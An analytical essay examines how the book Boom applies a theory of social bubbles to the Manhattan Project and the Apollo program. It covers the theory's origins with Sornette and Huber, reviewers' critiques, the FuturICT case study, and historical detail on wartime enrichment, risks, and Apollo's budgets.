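# The Manhattan Project and Apollo as Bubbles in Tobias Huber and Byrne Hobart's Boom

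## How a theory of financial bubbles came to cover government projects, 2007–2024

*Boom: Bubbles and the End of Stagnation* is a 2024 book by Byrne Hobart, who writes the business and technology newsletter The Diff, and Tobias Huber, a writer and technology investor. According to its publisher, Stripe Press, large technological advances arise from the same dynamics that govern financial bubbles. The book's cases include Bitcoin and Moore's law, the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. They also include two U.S. government programs: the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and Apollo, which landed people on the Moon.

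The Manhattan Project and Apollo are the odd members of the list because nobody could buy a share in either, so neither had a price that could inflate. In an ordinary bubble, buyers push an asset's price far above anything its future earnings could justify, many of them hoping to sell to somebody else, until the price collapses. Even a friendly reviewer, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Bubble* (2025), granted that the two projects "might not seem like bubbles in the conventional sense."

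### From prices to projects

The use of "bubble" beyond finance began with Didier Sornette, a professor at ETH Zurich who uses methods from physics to study market crashes. In *Nurturing Breakthroughs* (Sornette 2007), a talk given in Ljubljana in May 2007, he started from the usual financial definition, in which excessive expectations of future price rises temporarily lift prices above what fundamentals warrant. He then adapted this definition to human affairs, where a bubble occurs when excessive public or political expectations of good outcomes cause "over-enthusiasm and unreasonable investment and efforts."

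That definition no longer mentions price or fundamental value, the benchmark against which economists judge a price. It relies instead on the word "unreasonable," by which Sornette means that people in a bubble take risks that a standard cost-benefit analysis would not justify.

Positive feedback drives bubbles. In a market, a recent rise makes a further rise more likely, partly because people imitate each other. Elsewhere in the talk, Sornette calculates how social contagion amplifies an outside push. The branching ratio, *n*, is the average number of further people whom each active person moves to act. A push of size *S* produces a total response of *S* + *nS* + *n*²*S* + …, which equals *S*/(1 − *n*) when *n* is below 1. The total is twice the original push at *n* = 0.5 and ten times at *n* = 0.9. When *n* is 1 or more, a local change can spread through the whole network. Sornette is discussing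 web downloads, book sales and social unrest here, and gives no value of *n* for any technological program.

Sornette called bubbles a "necessary evil" because, he argued, societies drift toward avoiding risk, and only collective over-enthusiasm gets them to explore options that mostly fail but occasionally bring enormous returns. The talk gives five examples: the British railway boom of the 1840s, Apollo, the Human Genome Project, the cloning of Dolly the sheep and the internet stocks of the late 1990s. The atomic bomb is not among them. Sornette's group later published full case studies of Apollo and the genome project.

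Huber took up the idea as Sornette's doctoral student. In his thesis, *Accelerating Innovation* (2021), he presents the social bubble hypothesis, which holds that interactions among a project's enthusiasts set off a feedback cycle that produces more commitment than a standard cost-benefit analysis could justify. He divides the life of such a bubble into four idealized phases.

1. Somebody invents an idea, project or technology, and a small group of technologists, investors or early adopters backs it strongly.
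2. Inflated expectations start a self-reinforcing loop. Aversion to risk falls, attention grows, and public or private money comes in.
3. The money and attention seem to validate the idea. A cycle of capital spending follows, ventures multiply, and the prices of the firms involved rise faster and faster.
4. Interest saturates. The project may end or capital may drain away, and market valuations may correct or crash.

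The third and fourth phases are still modeled on stock market bubbles. Huber qualifies the ending with "potentially," which lets a project with no market price count as a bubble that ended only because people lost interest. He does not test this extension in the thesis. His two case studies, Bitcoin and the clean-technology boom of 2004 to 2008, both had plenty of investors and valuations, and for Apollo he cites the group's earlier work.

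The clean-technology study also illustrates how the group judges its cases. Many of the ventures failed spectacularly, and Huber concedes that a critic could say the money would have done more good in nuclear power. He still judges the episode a net benefit to society, arguing that it cut costs, made young technologies less risky and changed the story people told about them.

Hobart was already connected to this research. Huber thanks him in the acknowledgments, and the clean-technology paper cites a 2020 essay from Hobart's newsletter, The Diff, on how bubbles and megaprojects "parallelize" innovation.

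### What Boom adds

The book's main new distinction is between mean-reversion bubbles and inflection bubbles, which differ in the future investors expect. Burnett's *The 'Inflection Bubble'* quotes a definition of a mean-reversion bubble, in which an asset's price climbs well above its historical average "for no good reason" and then returns to it. Subprime mortgages are the standard case. In an inflection bubble, investors decide that the future will differ sharply from the past. Long extracts in Stratechery's *The Benefits of Bubbles* give Amazon as an example. It was a bet on a store with unlimited shelf space, whereas the ordinary bet would have been on a slightly better bookshop.

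According to Arena Magazine's *Bubbling Up*, the two kinds of bubble also differ in how they are financed. Borrowed money drives mean-reversion bubbles, so falling prices force investors to sell, and the selling spreads the damage. Equity drives inflection bubbles, and a bust is less likely to set off a wider crisis. A government appropriation is neither a leveraged bet nor an equity stake, so this distinction hardly applies to a state program.

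The theory's account of coordination carries over better to government projects. When one group invests in a vision of the future, it lowers the risk for everyone who wants to build another part of it. Internet providers and search engines made online shops worth starting, and the shops encouraged businesses funded by advertising. Advertising paid for free content, which gave the internet providers a better product to sell. In *Reviewing 'Boom'*, the blogger tflora recognized the coordination problem from a first job at an organization that needed ten things to work before its own one had any chance. That fragility discouraged the other nine would-be participants. tflora thought a bubble would have helped a great deal.

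If everybody expects the missing pieces to arrive, nobody waits for them, and people work in parallel on things they would otherwise have done in sequence. They can also try competing approaches to a single problem at the same time.

According to *Are We Under-Bubbled?* in The New Atlantis, Hobart and Huber make "definite optimism" a mark of bubbles, meaning a belief that the future will be better in a specific way that people can plan and build. The idea owes much to the investor Peter Thiel. In his thesis, Huber had already called a definite vision of the future essential.

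The second half of the book's title refers to a slowdown that Huber and Hobart date to about 1970. They ask whether a child born today will live through as much change as one born a century ago, in the early days of cars and telephones. They blame the slowdown on a growing aversion to risk in finance, politics, science and culture. In *Masters of Boom*, an interview with Blaze Media, Hobart also points to demography, arguing that politics becomes more about blunting risk as the number of voters who have already done reasonably well grows. Huber calls stagnation a "fundamentally religious" problem, caused by the loss of anything transcendent to give life meaning. On this view, a bubble would be a remedy for stagnation as well as a way to fund projects, because it gives people something to believe in.

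The claim that spiritual weakness is the root cause of stagnation is the least secure part of the argument. Arena Magazine's reviewer found it far from obvious, and noted that a world with AI models solving PhD-level mathematics does not feel especially stagnant. The remark about AI was published on the same day as the book and is more persuasive now.

The spiritual strand helps explain why people would throw themselves into a bubble that offers them no stake to sell. In closing chapters quoted by The New Atlantis, Hobart and Huber write that investments can vanish but that the memory of belonging to "a tiny band of people trying to change the world" is timeless. That motive can be strong even in a physicist on a government salary. The Greek word for it is *thymos*, Plato's name for the part of the soul that wants honor and achievement more than comfort or gain.

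It is hard to tell which parts of Boom Huber wrote and which Hobart wrote. In the Blaze Media interview, Huber says that they each took the lead on different chapters, and that he concentrated on the overall structure and the philosophical and theological ideas while Hobart backed these up with concrete historical material. Hobart says that constant revision "dissolved the notion of clear authorship." Neither says who took the lead on the chapters about the bomb and the Moon landing.

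### What would count as not a bubble?

In his 2024 review of *Boom* on Bayesian Investor, Peter McCluskey calls the claim that bubbles are good "somewhat true," but says this is partly because Huber and Hobart redefine a bubble in ways that help make it true. He notes that their concept covers the QAnon conspiracy theory and the vaccine maker Moderna as well as the Manhattan Project and Apollo. An earlier essay on the same theme, on the venture capital firm a16z's website, extended the dynamic to marriage.

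The reviewer in American Affairs' *It's So Over, We're So Back* objects that "if everything is a bubble, then nothing is," and would call the Manhattan Project and Apollo simply "projects" because the government set a specific goal, planned the work and paid for it. In the reviewer's view, real bubbles grow from the bottom up through private actors, as Bitcoin and fracking did. tflora likewise objects that bubbles are supposed to be emergent, while talent and money in these projects went largely where those at the top sent them.

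Redefining "bubble" is acceptable in itself. Sornette announced the wider meaning openly in 2007, and a mechanism seen in financial markets might well operate in laboratories too. But the wider definition must still exclude some projects to be useful. The hypothesis claims that commitment to a project exceeded what a sober analysis would support, and that this commitment grew by feedback among believers. Either claim could in principle be false of a given project.

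If a project costs *C*, has a probability *p* of success and would be worth *V*, a cautious planner approves it whenever *pV* is greater than *C*. If the estimates available at the time passed that test, the spending can be explained without a bubble. But *V* is rarely a market figure, and it is hard to say what it was worth to have an atomic bomb before Germany did or to reach the Moon before the Soviet Union. Any project can therefore be classed as a bubble or not, depending on the *V* chosen. Historians can at least narrow the range by asking what odds and stakes the decision-makers believed they faced.

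Feedback is easier to trace. Sornette's talk distinguishes between outside shocks to a system and cascades that build up within it, and the distinction applies to budgets as well as book sales. If people and money arrived in a single step after an order from the top, then *S* was large and *n* was small, and "bubble" is the wrong word. The word fits if recruits brought in more recruits and spending rose with the excitement, ahead of the technical results. Parallel work is weak evidence either way, because an official with enough money can tell several teams to try several methods at once without anyone being carried away.

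### Famous successes

The choice of cases is a separate worry. Stripe Press describes the book's method as inductive, with Hobart and Huber starting from some of the most significant breakthroughs of the past hundred years and working backward to their causes. If a hundred projects inspire fervent belief and five succeed, a study of those five will find fervor every time, even if fervor had no effect or lowered their odds. To learn whether belief helps, one would also need to study the ninety-five failures and some successes that nobody was fervent about.

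Hobart and Huber discuss busts, including the dot-com crash, but mostly to show what good came of them. The New Atlantis' reviewer notes how little they say about Theranos, the blood-testing company whose founders turned to fraud when the technology did not work. The reviewer worries that a reader of *Boom* could easily join the next Theranos.

Their defense is that a few enormous successes more than outweigh the failures. Sornette's talk gives this argument some mathematical support but also shows its limits. In many fields, the chance of a return larger than *x* falls off roughly as *x* to the power −*α*. Sornette reports an *α* of about 1.5 for the box-office takings of top Hollywood films and about two-thirds for the value of new drugs. When *α* is below 1, as it is for drugs, the distribution has no finite mean. The largest success in any sample dominates the average, which doesn't settle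 as the sample grows. Two giant successes may therefore outweigh a thousand losses and still be useless for estimating the value of the next project. The American Affairs reviewer similarly complains that the book's framework can identify a good bubble only in retrospect.

### A bubble caught early

For one study, Sornette's group chose its case, a project called FuturICT, before anyone knew the outcome. In 2009 the European Commission launched a competition for research projects of "Man on the Moon" scope, each to receive €1 billion over ten years. Twenty-one pilot projects entered, and FuturICT was one of six to reach the final. Conceived by Dirk Helbing at ETH Zurich, it proposed, among other things, a "Living Earth Simulator" to model society on a global scale and warn policymakers of crises. Its press release invoked Apollo. More than 300 academics took part, and nearly 2,000 people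 registered as supporters.

Gisler and Sornette (2021), in *Testing the Social Bubble Hypothesis*, analyzed FuturICT's documents and drew on 31 interviews from November 2011 to August 2012. Monika Gisler also attended the project's workshops as an ethnographer. Sornette led one of its focus areas, so he was not a detached observer.

The hypothesis predicts that participants focus on the rewards and forget the risks. FuturICT's leaders did roughly that, but most other participants did not. More than 60% of the interviewees said the project would by no means deliver what it promised, and half of those thought this was normal for research. Some critics called its goals utopian but stayed. People took part for a chance of funding, useful contacts or a push for their own research, or because they feared being left out, and one said that to stay away was to "miss the wave of the time."

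Yet by a rough count, at least half of the interviewees who were not leaders or administrators spent 20% or more of their time on the project while funding was still uncertain, and the mood at the workshops was eager. Gisler and Sornette conclude that FuturICT was a social bubble at the level of the group, because individuals stayed aware of the risks but acted together as if they had forgotten them. The Commission turned FuturICT down in January 2013.

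This partly answers the selection problem, because the case is a failure and the interviews record what people thought before they knew the outcome. But it is a single case, and the project ended before the main funding arrived, so it can't show whether fervent projects deliver what they promise.

The conclusion about the group is weaker than the interviews behind it. Two of the six finalists would win, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis might justify a scientist spending a fifth of their working time on a one-in-three chance at a share of a billion euros, with good contacts even if they lost. Most participants also saw the risks clearly. Gisler and Sornette admit that this seems at first to contradict their hypothesis, but they ended up treating it as a refinement. If private confidence and private doubt both fit a bubble, interviews about belief cannot establish that there was one. Comparing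 FuturICT with the twenty other pilots, including the two that won, might have helped, but the only interview outside FuturICT was with one scientist in the same field.

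## The Manhattan Project, 1939–1945

On October 11, 1939, the economist Alexander Sachs met President Franklin Roosevelt to discuss a letter from Albert Einstein, according to the Department of Energy's history of the Manhattan Project. Einstein warned that a chain reaction in uranium now looked probable and might lead to extremely powerful bombs. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, so Germany might well build such a bomb first.

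Hobart calls what followed a bubble because belief in the bomb was self-reinforcing. In *How Bubbles Power Breakthroughs* (2025), an interview on the podcast What's Your Problem, he says that people took the idea of building it more seriously "as other people take it more seriously." When J. Robert Oppenheimer, later director of the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, gave his time to the project, others concluded that it would really happen. Many of the physicists who had fled Central and Eastern Europe for the Allied countries also ended up in that small town. Hobart describes the result as a "serendipity machine" for overhearing new ideas.

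Much of this had causes unrelated to the bomb. The refugees were fleeing Hitler and would have left Europe even if nobody had thought of a bomb. Hobart also credits the Depression, when the government was hiring and private firms mostly weren't, with drawing ambitious people into public service. In Sornette's formula, these events make the initial push *S* large but leave the branching ratio *n* unknown.

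The early years are better evidence of feedback, because commitment came before results. Experiments in the spring of 1940 neither proved nor disproved that a chain reaction was possible, according to a memorandum quoted by Smyth in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's account of the project. Vannevar Bush, an engineer who organized American wartime science, and his deputy James Conant ran the program from mid-1940 to mid-1942, as Blank (2023) stresses in *Before there was Oppenheimer there was Vannevar Bush*. In late 1941 Bush asked a National Academy of Sciences committee to review the project's prospects again. According to SHiPS's *The Committee on Uranium, 1939*, a teaching resource, he had stacked the committee and got the verdict he wanted.

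The Manhattan Project looks like a bubble, but the evidence that a bomb could be built was also improving. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees in Britain, had calculated that a bomb was physically feasible, and by 1941 tests on plutonium had opened a second route to building one.

Belief also led some people to seek out the project themselves. *Women, minorities, and the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2015) tells how the nuclear physicist Katharine Way heard rumors of something big in Chicago, telephoned her former supervisor and talked her way onto the project.

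Most of the workforce can't have joined that way. The project formally began under the Army in August 1942 and cost about $2 billion. *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) puts peak staffing at about 125,000 in mid-1944 and cites Wellerstein's estimate that 485,000 people had worked on the project by August 1945. The National Park Service's *Science & Engineering of the Manhattan Project* puts the total well above 600,000. Most of these people did not know what they were making. At Hanford, the plutonium works in Washington State, so many workers quit that the contractor DuPont hired more than 94,000 people to keep an average of 22,500 on the job. If there was a bubble, it was among scientists and officials, while everyone else joined under orders or for the wages.

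### Several routes at once

Most of the money went to making the explosive material. Oak Ridge, the uranium complex in Tennessee, cost about $1.2 billion and Hanford about $390 million.

A bomb needs either uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium, or plutonium, which hardly exists in nature. Uranium-235 is chemically identical to the common uranium-238 and only slightly lighter, so separating the two is extremely difficult. The project ended up building plants for four processes.

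- Electromagnetic separation sends charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field. The lighter atoms curve more sharply, and collectors catch them separately.
- Gaseous diffusion pumps a uranium gas through membranes with millions of tiny holes. Lighter molecules get through slightly more often, and the Oak Ridge plant repeated the step in 2,892 tanks.
- Thermal diffusion holds a uranium compound between a hot surface and a cold one. The lighter isotope drifts toward the hot side.
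- Reactors turn uranium-238 into plutonium, a different element, which chemists can then extract.

An ordinary business would have picked the most promising method. In City Journal's *Bubbles and Innovation*, Hobart imagines that a smaller budget had forced the Manhattan Project to do the same, and that it had guessed wrong. It would have become the "Manhattan boondoggle," with congressional hearings on how physicists had tricked the government into paying for a science project. He also says in the podcast that people on such a project should assume they were very lucky if they succeed without wasting money. He compares this to a hedge fund telling a manager who makes money on 55% of trades to accept 53% and trade more.

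Hobart is wrong about Oak Ridge when he says of the plants that "some of them worked, some of them didn't." General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, recalled in a passage reprinted in Isegoria's *The demands for copper to be used in defense projects far exceeded* (2025) that practical considerations had narrowed the methods of enriching uranium to two, electromagnetic separation and gaseous diffusion. Work on a thermal diffusion plant began only in mid-1944. Popp and colleagues describe how engineers then ran the three plants partly in parallel and partly in series, and kept rearranging the flow as new equipment started up.

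None of Oak Ridge's three enrichment plants was plainly surplus. By 1945 the thermal plant was raising the share of uranium-235 from 0.7% to about 0.86%, the gaseous diffusion plant was raising it further, and the electromagnetic plant was completing the enrichment. The thermal plant's small increase mattered because feed that is a fifth richer lets the same electromagnetic machine collect about a fifth more uranium-235 in an hour. Even with all three plants, Oak Ridge had made only about 70 kilograms of enriched uranium by mid-August 1945, enough for one bomb.

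Other work really was wasted. Groves dropped a fifth method, the centrifuge, at the research stage, and Los Alamos abandoned its first design for a plutonium bomb, which would have used a gun to fire one piece of plutonium into another, as in the uranium bomb. In the spring of 1944 Emilio Segrè's group found that plutonium from a reactor contained too much of an isotope that splits spontaneously. The chain reaction would start before the pieces had come together, and the bomb would fizzle.

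In July Oppenheimer gave up the plutonium gun, and he soon reorganized the laboratory around implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it is dense enough to explode. A small group had been studying implosion since 1943. In the autumn of that year, according to the biography excerpted in Patel's *American Prometheus Highlights*, the mathematician John von Neumann calculated that it was possible in theory, and Oppenheimer was willing to bet on it. This sideline is a better example for Hobart than the uranium plants, because without it Hanford's plutonium would have been useless in 1945.

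### What a sober planner would have paid for

Suppose each route costs the same and independently has a 40% chance of working. The chance that all *n* routes fail is 0.6ⁿ, so the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.6ⁿ. An extra route is worth building if the chance it adds, multiplied by the value of success, exceeds its cost. The last two columns give that value in units of one route's cost.

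| Routes built | Chance of at least one success | Added by the last route | Value added if success is worth 10 routes | Value added if success is worth 20 routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40 points | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 64% | 24 points | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 78.4% | 14.4 points | 1.44 | 2.88 |
| 4 | 87% | 8.6 points | 0.86 | 1.73 |

If success is worth ten times the cost of a route, the third route is worth funding but the fourth isn't. If success is worth twenty times the cost, the fourth is worth funding too.

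Reaching this result doesn't require excessive enthusiasm. Hobart makes much the same argument when he says that diversifying improves the risk-adjusted return if a plant either works very well or hardly works at all. His interviewer, Jacob Goldstein, says that taking such risks is "actually rational" if the alternative is a Nazi bomb. But the social bubble hypothesis is about commitment beyond what a cost-benefit analysis would justify, and such an analysis justifies this spending. If the Manhattan Project was a bubble in that sense, the excess must have been in the beliefs used in the calculation.

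One such belief is that a bomb was possible. If it wasn't, every route would have failed. Suppose the planners had given it even odds, with each route's 40% chance applying only if a bomb could work. Every gain in the table would then halve. If a bomb was worth ten times the cost of one route, the third route would add only 0.72 times its cost and would no longer be worth funding. Hobart concedes the point when he says that "we really lucked out" that the bomb was physically possible.

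The other belief concerns time. A planner in no hurry would build one route at a time, starting the next only if the last one failed. Up to four attempts would give the same 87% chance of success, but the planner would build on average 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216, or about 2.2, routes instead of 4. Building the additional 1.8 routes only saves time. The value of that time depended on how close Germany was to a bomb, and fear of a German bomb also determined how much danger the project's leaders would accept.

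### Risks and who accepted them

In the summer of 1942, at a meeting of theorists in Berkeley, Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. At a high enough temperature, two nitrogen nuclei can fuse into magnesium and helium and release energy. If this energy exceeded what the hot air lost as radiation, the reaction would spread. Oppenheimer took the idea so seriously that he traveled to Michigan to consult Arthur Compton, the head of the project's Chicago laboratory. Hans Bethe soon found that the air would lose more energy than the reaction released. Teller and two colleagues wrote up a fuller calculation in 1946, after the bombs had gone off. They reached the same conclusion on assumptions that favored ignition, but still thought that more work was highly desirable.

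Compton later gave the writer Pearl Buck the impression that he would have stopped the project if the odds of igniting the atmosphere had exceeded about three in a million. Bethe maintained that the physics ruled ignition out and that there were no odds to quote. He was right about the physics, but the chance of an error in the calculation was surely higher than three in a million. In 1954, American weapon designers set off a 15-megaton explosion when they expected about 6, because they had overlooked a reaction in lithium. A few physicists settled the question of atmospheric ignition among themselves, and secrecy prevented anyone outside the project from checking their work.

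Even fewer people were involved in deciding where to build the first reactor. Compton had meant to build it in a forest outside Chicago, but a labor dispute held up construction. Enrico Fermi persuaded him that it would be safe under the stands of a football field at the University of Chicago. Compton did not ask the university's president, because he thought the president would have to refuse. Fermi's argument relied on the neutrons, under 1% of the total, that emerge seconds after a nucleus splits. A reactor that needs these late neutrons to keep going gains power slowly enough for people to push the control rods back in. Fermi started the reactor on December 2, 1942, and held its power to about half a watt, and nothing went wrong.

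Radiation did hurt people. At Los Alamos, according to Wellerstein, experimenters brought uranium or plutonium to the edge of a chain reaction to measure how much of it a bomb needed. The laboratory's health group was responsible only for making sure that the men doing these experiments knew the dangers. Harry Daghlian died after an accident with a plutonium core in 1945, and Louis Slotin died after another with the same core less than a year later. Any visitor could walk near the exhaust of a small research reactor, where 45 minutes' exposure could use up a full year's allowance even by the lax standards of the time. Apparently nobody ever ran long-term studies of how such exposures affected the workers' health.

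Congress knew very little about the project. The Army could hide the money in its budget, and the War Department waited until 1944 to tell a handful of congressional leaders what it was for. Harry Truman, whose Senate committee investigated war contracts, agreed in 1943 not to investigate the project, and learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. Government officials did worry about hearings like the ones Hobart imagines. In March 1945 James Byrnes, the director of war mobilization, warned Roosevelt that spending was nearing $2 billion with no assurance of a result, and that failure would bring relentless investigation. The secrecy worked less well against the Soviet Union. Groves's security forces opened mail and tapped telephones but, Wellerstein notes, did not catch one spy at Los Alamos.

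*Boom* treats weak oversight as an advantage. In a sentence that Goldstein reads out, Hobart and Huber list "surprisingly poor accountability" among the sources of transformative progress, along with a unified vision and vast funding. The physical dangers seem to get less attention. An unsigned online summary of the book gives four themes for the Manhattan Project chapter: the migration of academics, the existential stakes, the parallel plants, and the calculating methods that contributed to modern computing. It doesn't list the risk of igniting the atmosphere, the Chicago reactor or radiation, though so short a summary could easily have left them out. In the podcast, Hobart acknowledges that it is easier to discuss optimal risk from behind a desk than as the first person handling uranium in a factory.

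### A race with one runner

For most of the war, the project's scientists and administrators firmly believed they were racing Germany, according to OSTI's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission*, a U.S. government history. They had good reason to worry. HistoryNet notes that the Germans had started work on uranium early and that, after the Allies damaged a Norwegian plant making heavy water, which was used in reactors, the Germans quickly repaired it.

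But the German army withdrew from uranium research in early 1942 to concentrate on weapons that could help sooner. By June, Albert Speer, the munitions minister, was convinced that pursuing a bomb was futile, and he put resources into the V-2 rocket instead. Popp and colleagues estimate the wartime nuclear budget at about 10 million marks, against 2 billion for the rocket. They conclude that Germany never started a bomb program. The historian Mark Walker judges the German scientists' efforts more generously, but agrees that the Nazi state never attempted the industrial work that a bomb required.

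American fears of a German bomb peaked in mid-1942, just as Germany was giving up on making one. Wellerstein notes that this was also when the United States moved from research to production, and he thinks the two were connected. The more feasible a bomb looked to American scientists, the more they worried that the Germans were already building one.

The best evidence that the Manhattan Project somewhat resembled a bubble is that the Americans inferred German progress from their own. The inference was reasonable, since physics is the same in both countries, but it meant that every success in Chicago or Berkeley could strengthen belief in the race without any news from Germany. Only the American side was racing, but secrecy kept both sides guessing. Much of the American secrecy was meant to hide the project from Germany, as Wellerstein (2013) explains in *What did the Nazis know about the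 Manhattan Project?*, and Plokhy, in *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*, describes German physicists growing increasingly worried about an American bomb.

The Alsos intelligence mission followed the Allied armies into Europe. At Strasbourg in November 1944, its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, found the papers of German nuclear scientists. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, he concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was not likely to get one in a reasonable time. The capture of the German laboratories and scientists in the spring of 1945 confirmed his conclusion.

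The work continued at full speed. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, had joined only to deter Hitler, and he left in December 1944 after learning that the Germans had abandoned their bomb. He is the only scientist known to have quit the project on grounds of conscience. David Hawkins, who also worked at the laboratory, remembered thinking that its scientists "were committed to building a bomb regardless of German progress."

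In The Diff's *Longreads Open Thread*, Hobart draws on an engineering history by Brian Potter and writes that the race with Germany was brief. Later the motives were the war in the Pacific and, though few would say so openly, a strong desire not to have wasted unprecedented sums. The desire not to waste money already spent is the sunk-cost fallacy. The war in the Pacific might have justified finishing the bomb by itself, because most of the money was already gone and an early end to the war was worth a great deal. But that was a different project from the one Einstein had proposed. Wellerstein, quoted by the museum, describes a gradual shift "from building a deterrent to building a first-strike weapon," aimed at a country with no bomb of its own.

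Germany surrendered in May 1945. The United States tested a plutonium bomb in New Mexico on July 16, then dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on August 6 and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki on August 9. Estimates of the number of people killed by the two bombings by the end of the year range from about 110,000 to 210,000.

### Hobart on the moral cost

Goldstein tells Hobart that the bomb isn't a happy example to start with in a book that favors technological progress. Hobart replies that he wishes he could rerun history a couple of million times and compare the deaths. From a purely utilitarian standpoint, he suspects that the bomb has saved lives on balance, because it led to nuclear power, which replaced some coal and so prevented deaths from dirty air. He argues that civilian reactors would have been much harder to fund without the bomb. But he says that if he had a button that would drop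 an atomic bomb on civilians in exchange for fewer respiratory deaths over the following decades, he "would have to give it a lot of thought."

The argument from nuclear power is weaker than it sounds. The bomb only sped up the arrival of reactors, which the Germans were working on and which would have come anyway. Hobart's calculation also leaves out the ongoing risk of nuclear war, which could outweigh the benefits of closing any number of coal plants. In The Diff, he adds that the steel, copper and labor used for the bomb could not equip soldiers, some of whom presumably died as a result.

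## The Apollo program, 1961–1972

On May 25, 1961, President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon and bringing him back safely before the end of the decade. Apollo 11 did so in July 1969, and by December 1972 twelve astronauts had walked on the Moon. The program cost up to $25 billion and employed about 400,000 people at its peak, most of them at private contractors.

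Gisler and Sornette (2008), in *Bubbles in Society*, made the academic case for calling Apollo a bubble. They searched histories, budgets, opinion polls and the lives of leading figures for signs of over-enthusiasm and excessive risk-taking. In their view, a special interest group deliberately started the program, and public belief then made its growth self-sustaining. They conclude that the bubble led to innumerable innovations, many at a cost out of proportion to the returns, though they allow that the returns may turn positive in the long run.

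Huber and Hobart's evidence about individuals is thin. They profile a handful of the hundreds of thousands of participants, and they chose those few because they were exceptional. One of them, John Stapp, was riding a rocket sled in 1953, years before Apollo existed, to find out how much deceleration a body could stand. Some of the astronauts they quote belong to the later space shuttle program. People like this would probably take risks with or without a bubble.

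### A few tenths of one percent

Gisler and Sornette's budget table is more useful. The last column here divides their Apollo figures by their figures for GDP.

| Fiscal year | NASA ($ million) | Apollo ($ million) | Apollo as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 1,672 | 160 | 0.03% |
| 1964 | 3,975 | 2,273 | 0.34% |
| 1966 | 4,512 | 2,967 | 0.38% |
| 1968 | 3,971 | 2,556 | 0.28% |
| 1970 | 3,114 | 1,686 | 0.16% |
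| 1972 | 2,508 | 601 | 0.05% |

On What's Your Problem, Hobart says that Apollo's expenses were a low single-digit percentage of GDP, which Goldstein takes to mean a couple of percent. The 1966 peak was about a fifth of that. The table may be somewhat low, since its Apollo column totals only $19.3 billion and its 1965 figure for NASA is $4.27 billion, compared with $5.25 billion in Logsdon's *Project Apollo*, a history published by NASA. But even on Logsdon's figures, NASA as a whole stayed below 0.8% of GDP. Hobart may have been thinking of the federal budget, of which Apollo once took 4%, according to a critique of the Apollo model in The New Atlantis.

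### What Kennedy thought he was buying

A Moon landing had enthusiasts inside NASA well before Kennedy took office. When a planning committee met in May 1959, George Low, who was in charge of human spaceflight at headquarters, wanted a landing as the long-range goal, partly because he thought it would be easier to sell. The committee could not agree at first, but Low lobbied its members and they adopted the goal a month later. Under the social bubble hypothesis, a bubble should start with this kind of enthusiasm, but the enthusiasm brought in almost no money. President Eisenhower replied that he "was not about to hock his jewels" when advisers told him a landing would cost $26 billion to $38 billion on top of $8 billion for Apollo itself.

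The funding came after the Soviet Union put Yuri Gagarin into orbit in April 1961 and a U.S.-backed invasion of Cuba failed a few days later. Kennedy asked Vice President Lyndon Johnson to find a space program with dramatic results that the United States could win. Wernher von Braun, the German engineer who led NASA's rocket development, told Johnson that a Moon landing needed a rocket ten times as powerful as anything the Soviets had, so they had no useful head start. NASA estimated that its ten-year plan, including the landing, would cost $33.7 billion. NASA's deputy head had already warned Kennedy that catching up might take a program like the Manhattan Project and cost $40 billion.

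Kennedy's estimates of Apollo's cost were, if anything, too high, whereas people in a bubble are supposed to lose sight of the cost. He was also clear about his aim. In a recorded meeting in November 1962, he told James Webb, the head of NASA, "I'm not that interested in space," and said that only beating the Soviets could justify spending so much so fast.

Vannevar Bush, who had pushed the atomic bomb forward when its prospects were uncertain, thought Kennedy overvalued the prestige that a Moon landing would bring. In April 1963 Bush wrote to Webb that Kennedy's handling of the Cuban missile crisis had done more for national prestige than a dozen trips to the Moon would, and suggested removing all dates from the plan.

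### Working backward from 1969

When Kennedy set the goal, NASA had managed 15 minutes of human spaceflight. *Hey Google, What's a Moonshot?* (Haigh 2019) describes how NASA's managers worked backward from the deadline. They identified when thousands of subsystems had to be ready for testing and assembly, then worked out when each one had to be designed and ordered. NASA avoided relying on scientific breakthroughs because nobody can schedule them. If two methods would both work, it chose the better-proven and more expensive one. This made Apollo a safer bet than the Manhattan Project, whose backers began without knowing whether a bomb was possible.

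The deadline also forced NASA to build interdependent parts at the same time. In November 1961, it hired North American Aviation to build the spacecraft, almost a year before it finally decided how the craft would get to the Moon. Unlike the Manhattan Project, however, NASA did not pay for rival approaches once it had chosen one.

Hobart argues that a definite goal keeps people going through setbacks. If the aim had been to find out whether a person could reach the Moon, any failed launch might have suggested that the answer was no. Because people took the landing as certain, a failure meant only that somebody's analysis was wrong. He adds that people could also be optimistic about just their own part of the program. He imagines an engineer who expects the program to fail but is sure that the spacesuit or guidance computer he is building will work, and who thinks that if money is going to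 be wasted, "let that money be wasted on me."

Such an engineer could be right to trust every part and still bet against the landing. If a landing needs 100 parts and each has a 99% chance of working, the chance that they all work is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. But then the engineers share an expectation that the funding will last and their colleagues will turn up, rather than a belief in the Moon landing. A government contract can create that expectation without any fervor. Hobart's engineer is also hypothetical. Gisler and Sornette note that most of the real contractors hedged by keeping other business so as not to depend too heavily on space.

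Hobart also sees religious motives in the program. He notes that it was named after a Greek god, and says that some of the people who worked on it thought God was unlikely to have made astronomical bodies only for people to look at from the ground. The name is poor evidence. According to Logsdon, Abe Silverstein, the NASA official who chose it, had also named Project Mercury and wanted to make a tradition of naming programs after gods. Hobart gives no examples of people who held the theological view, though some surely did.

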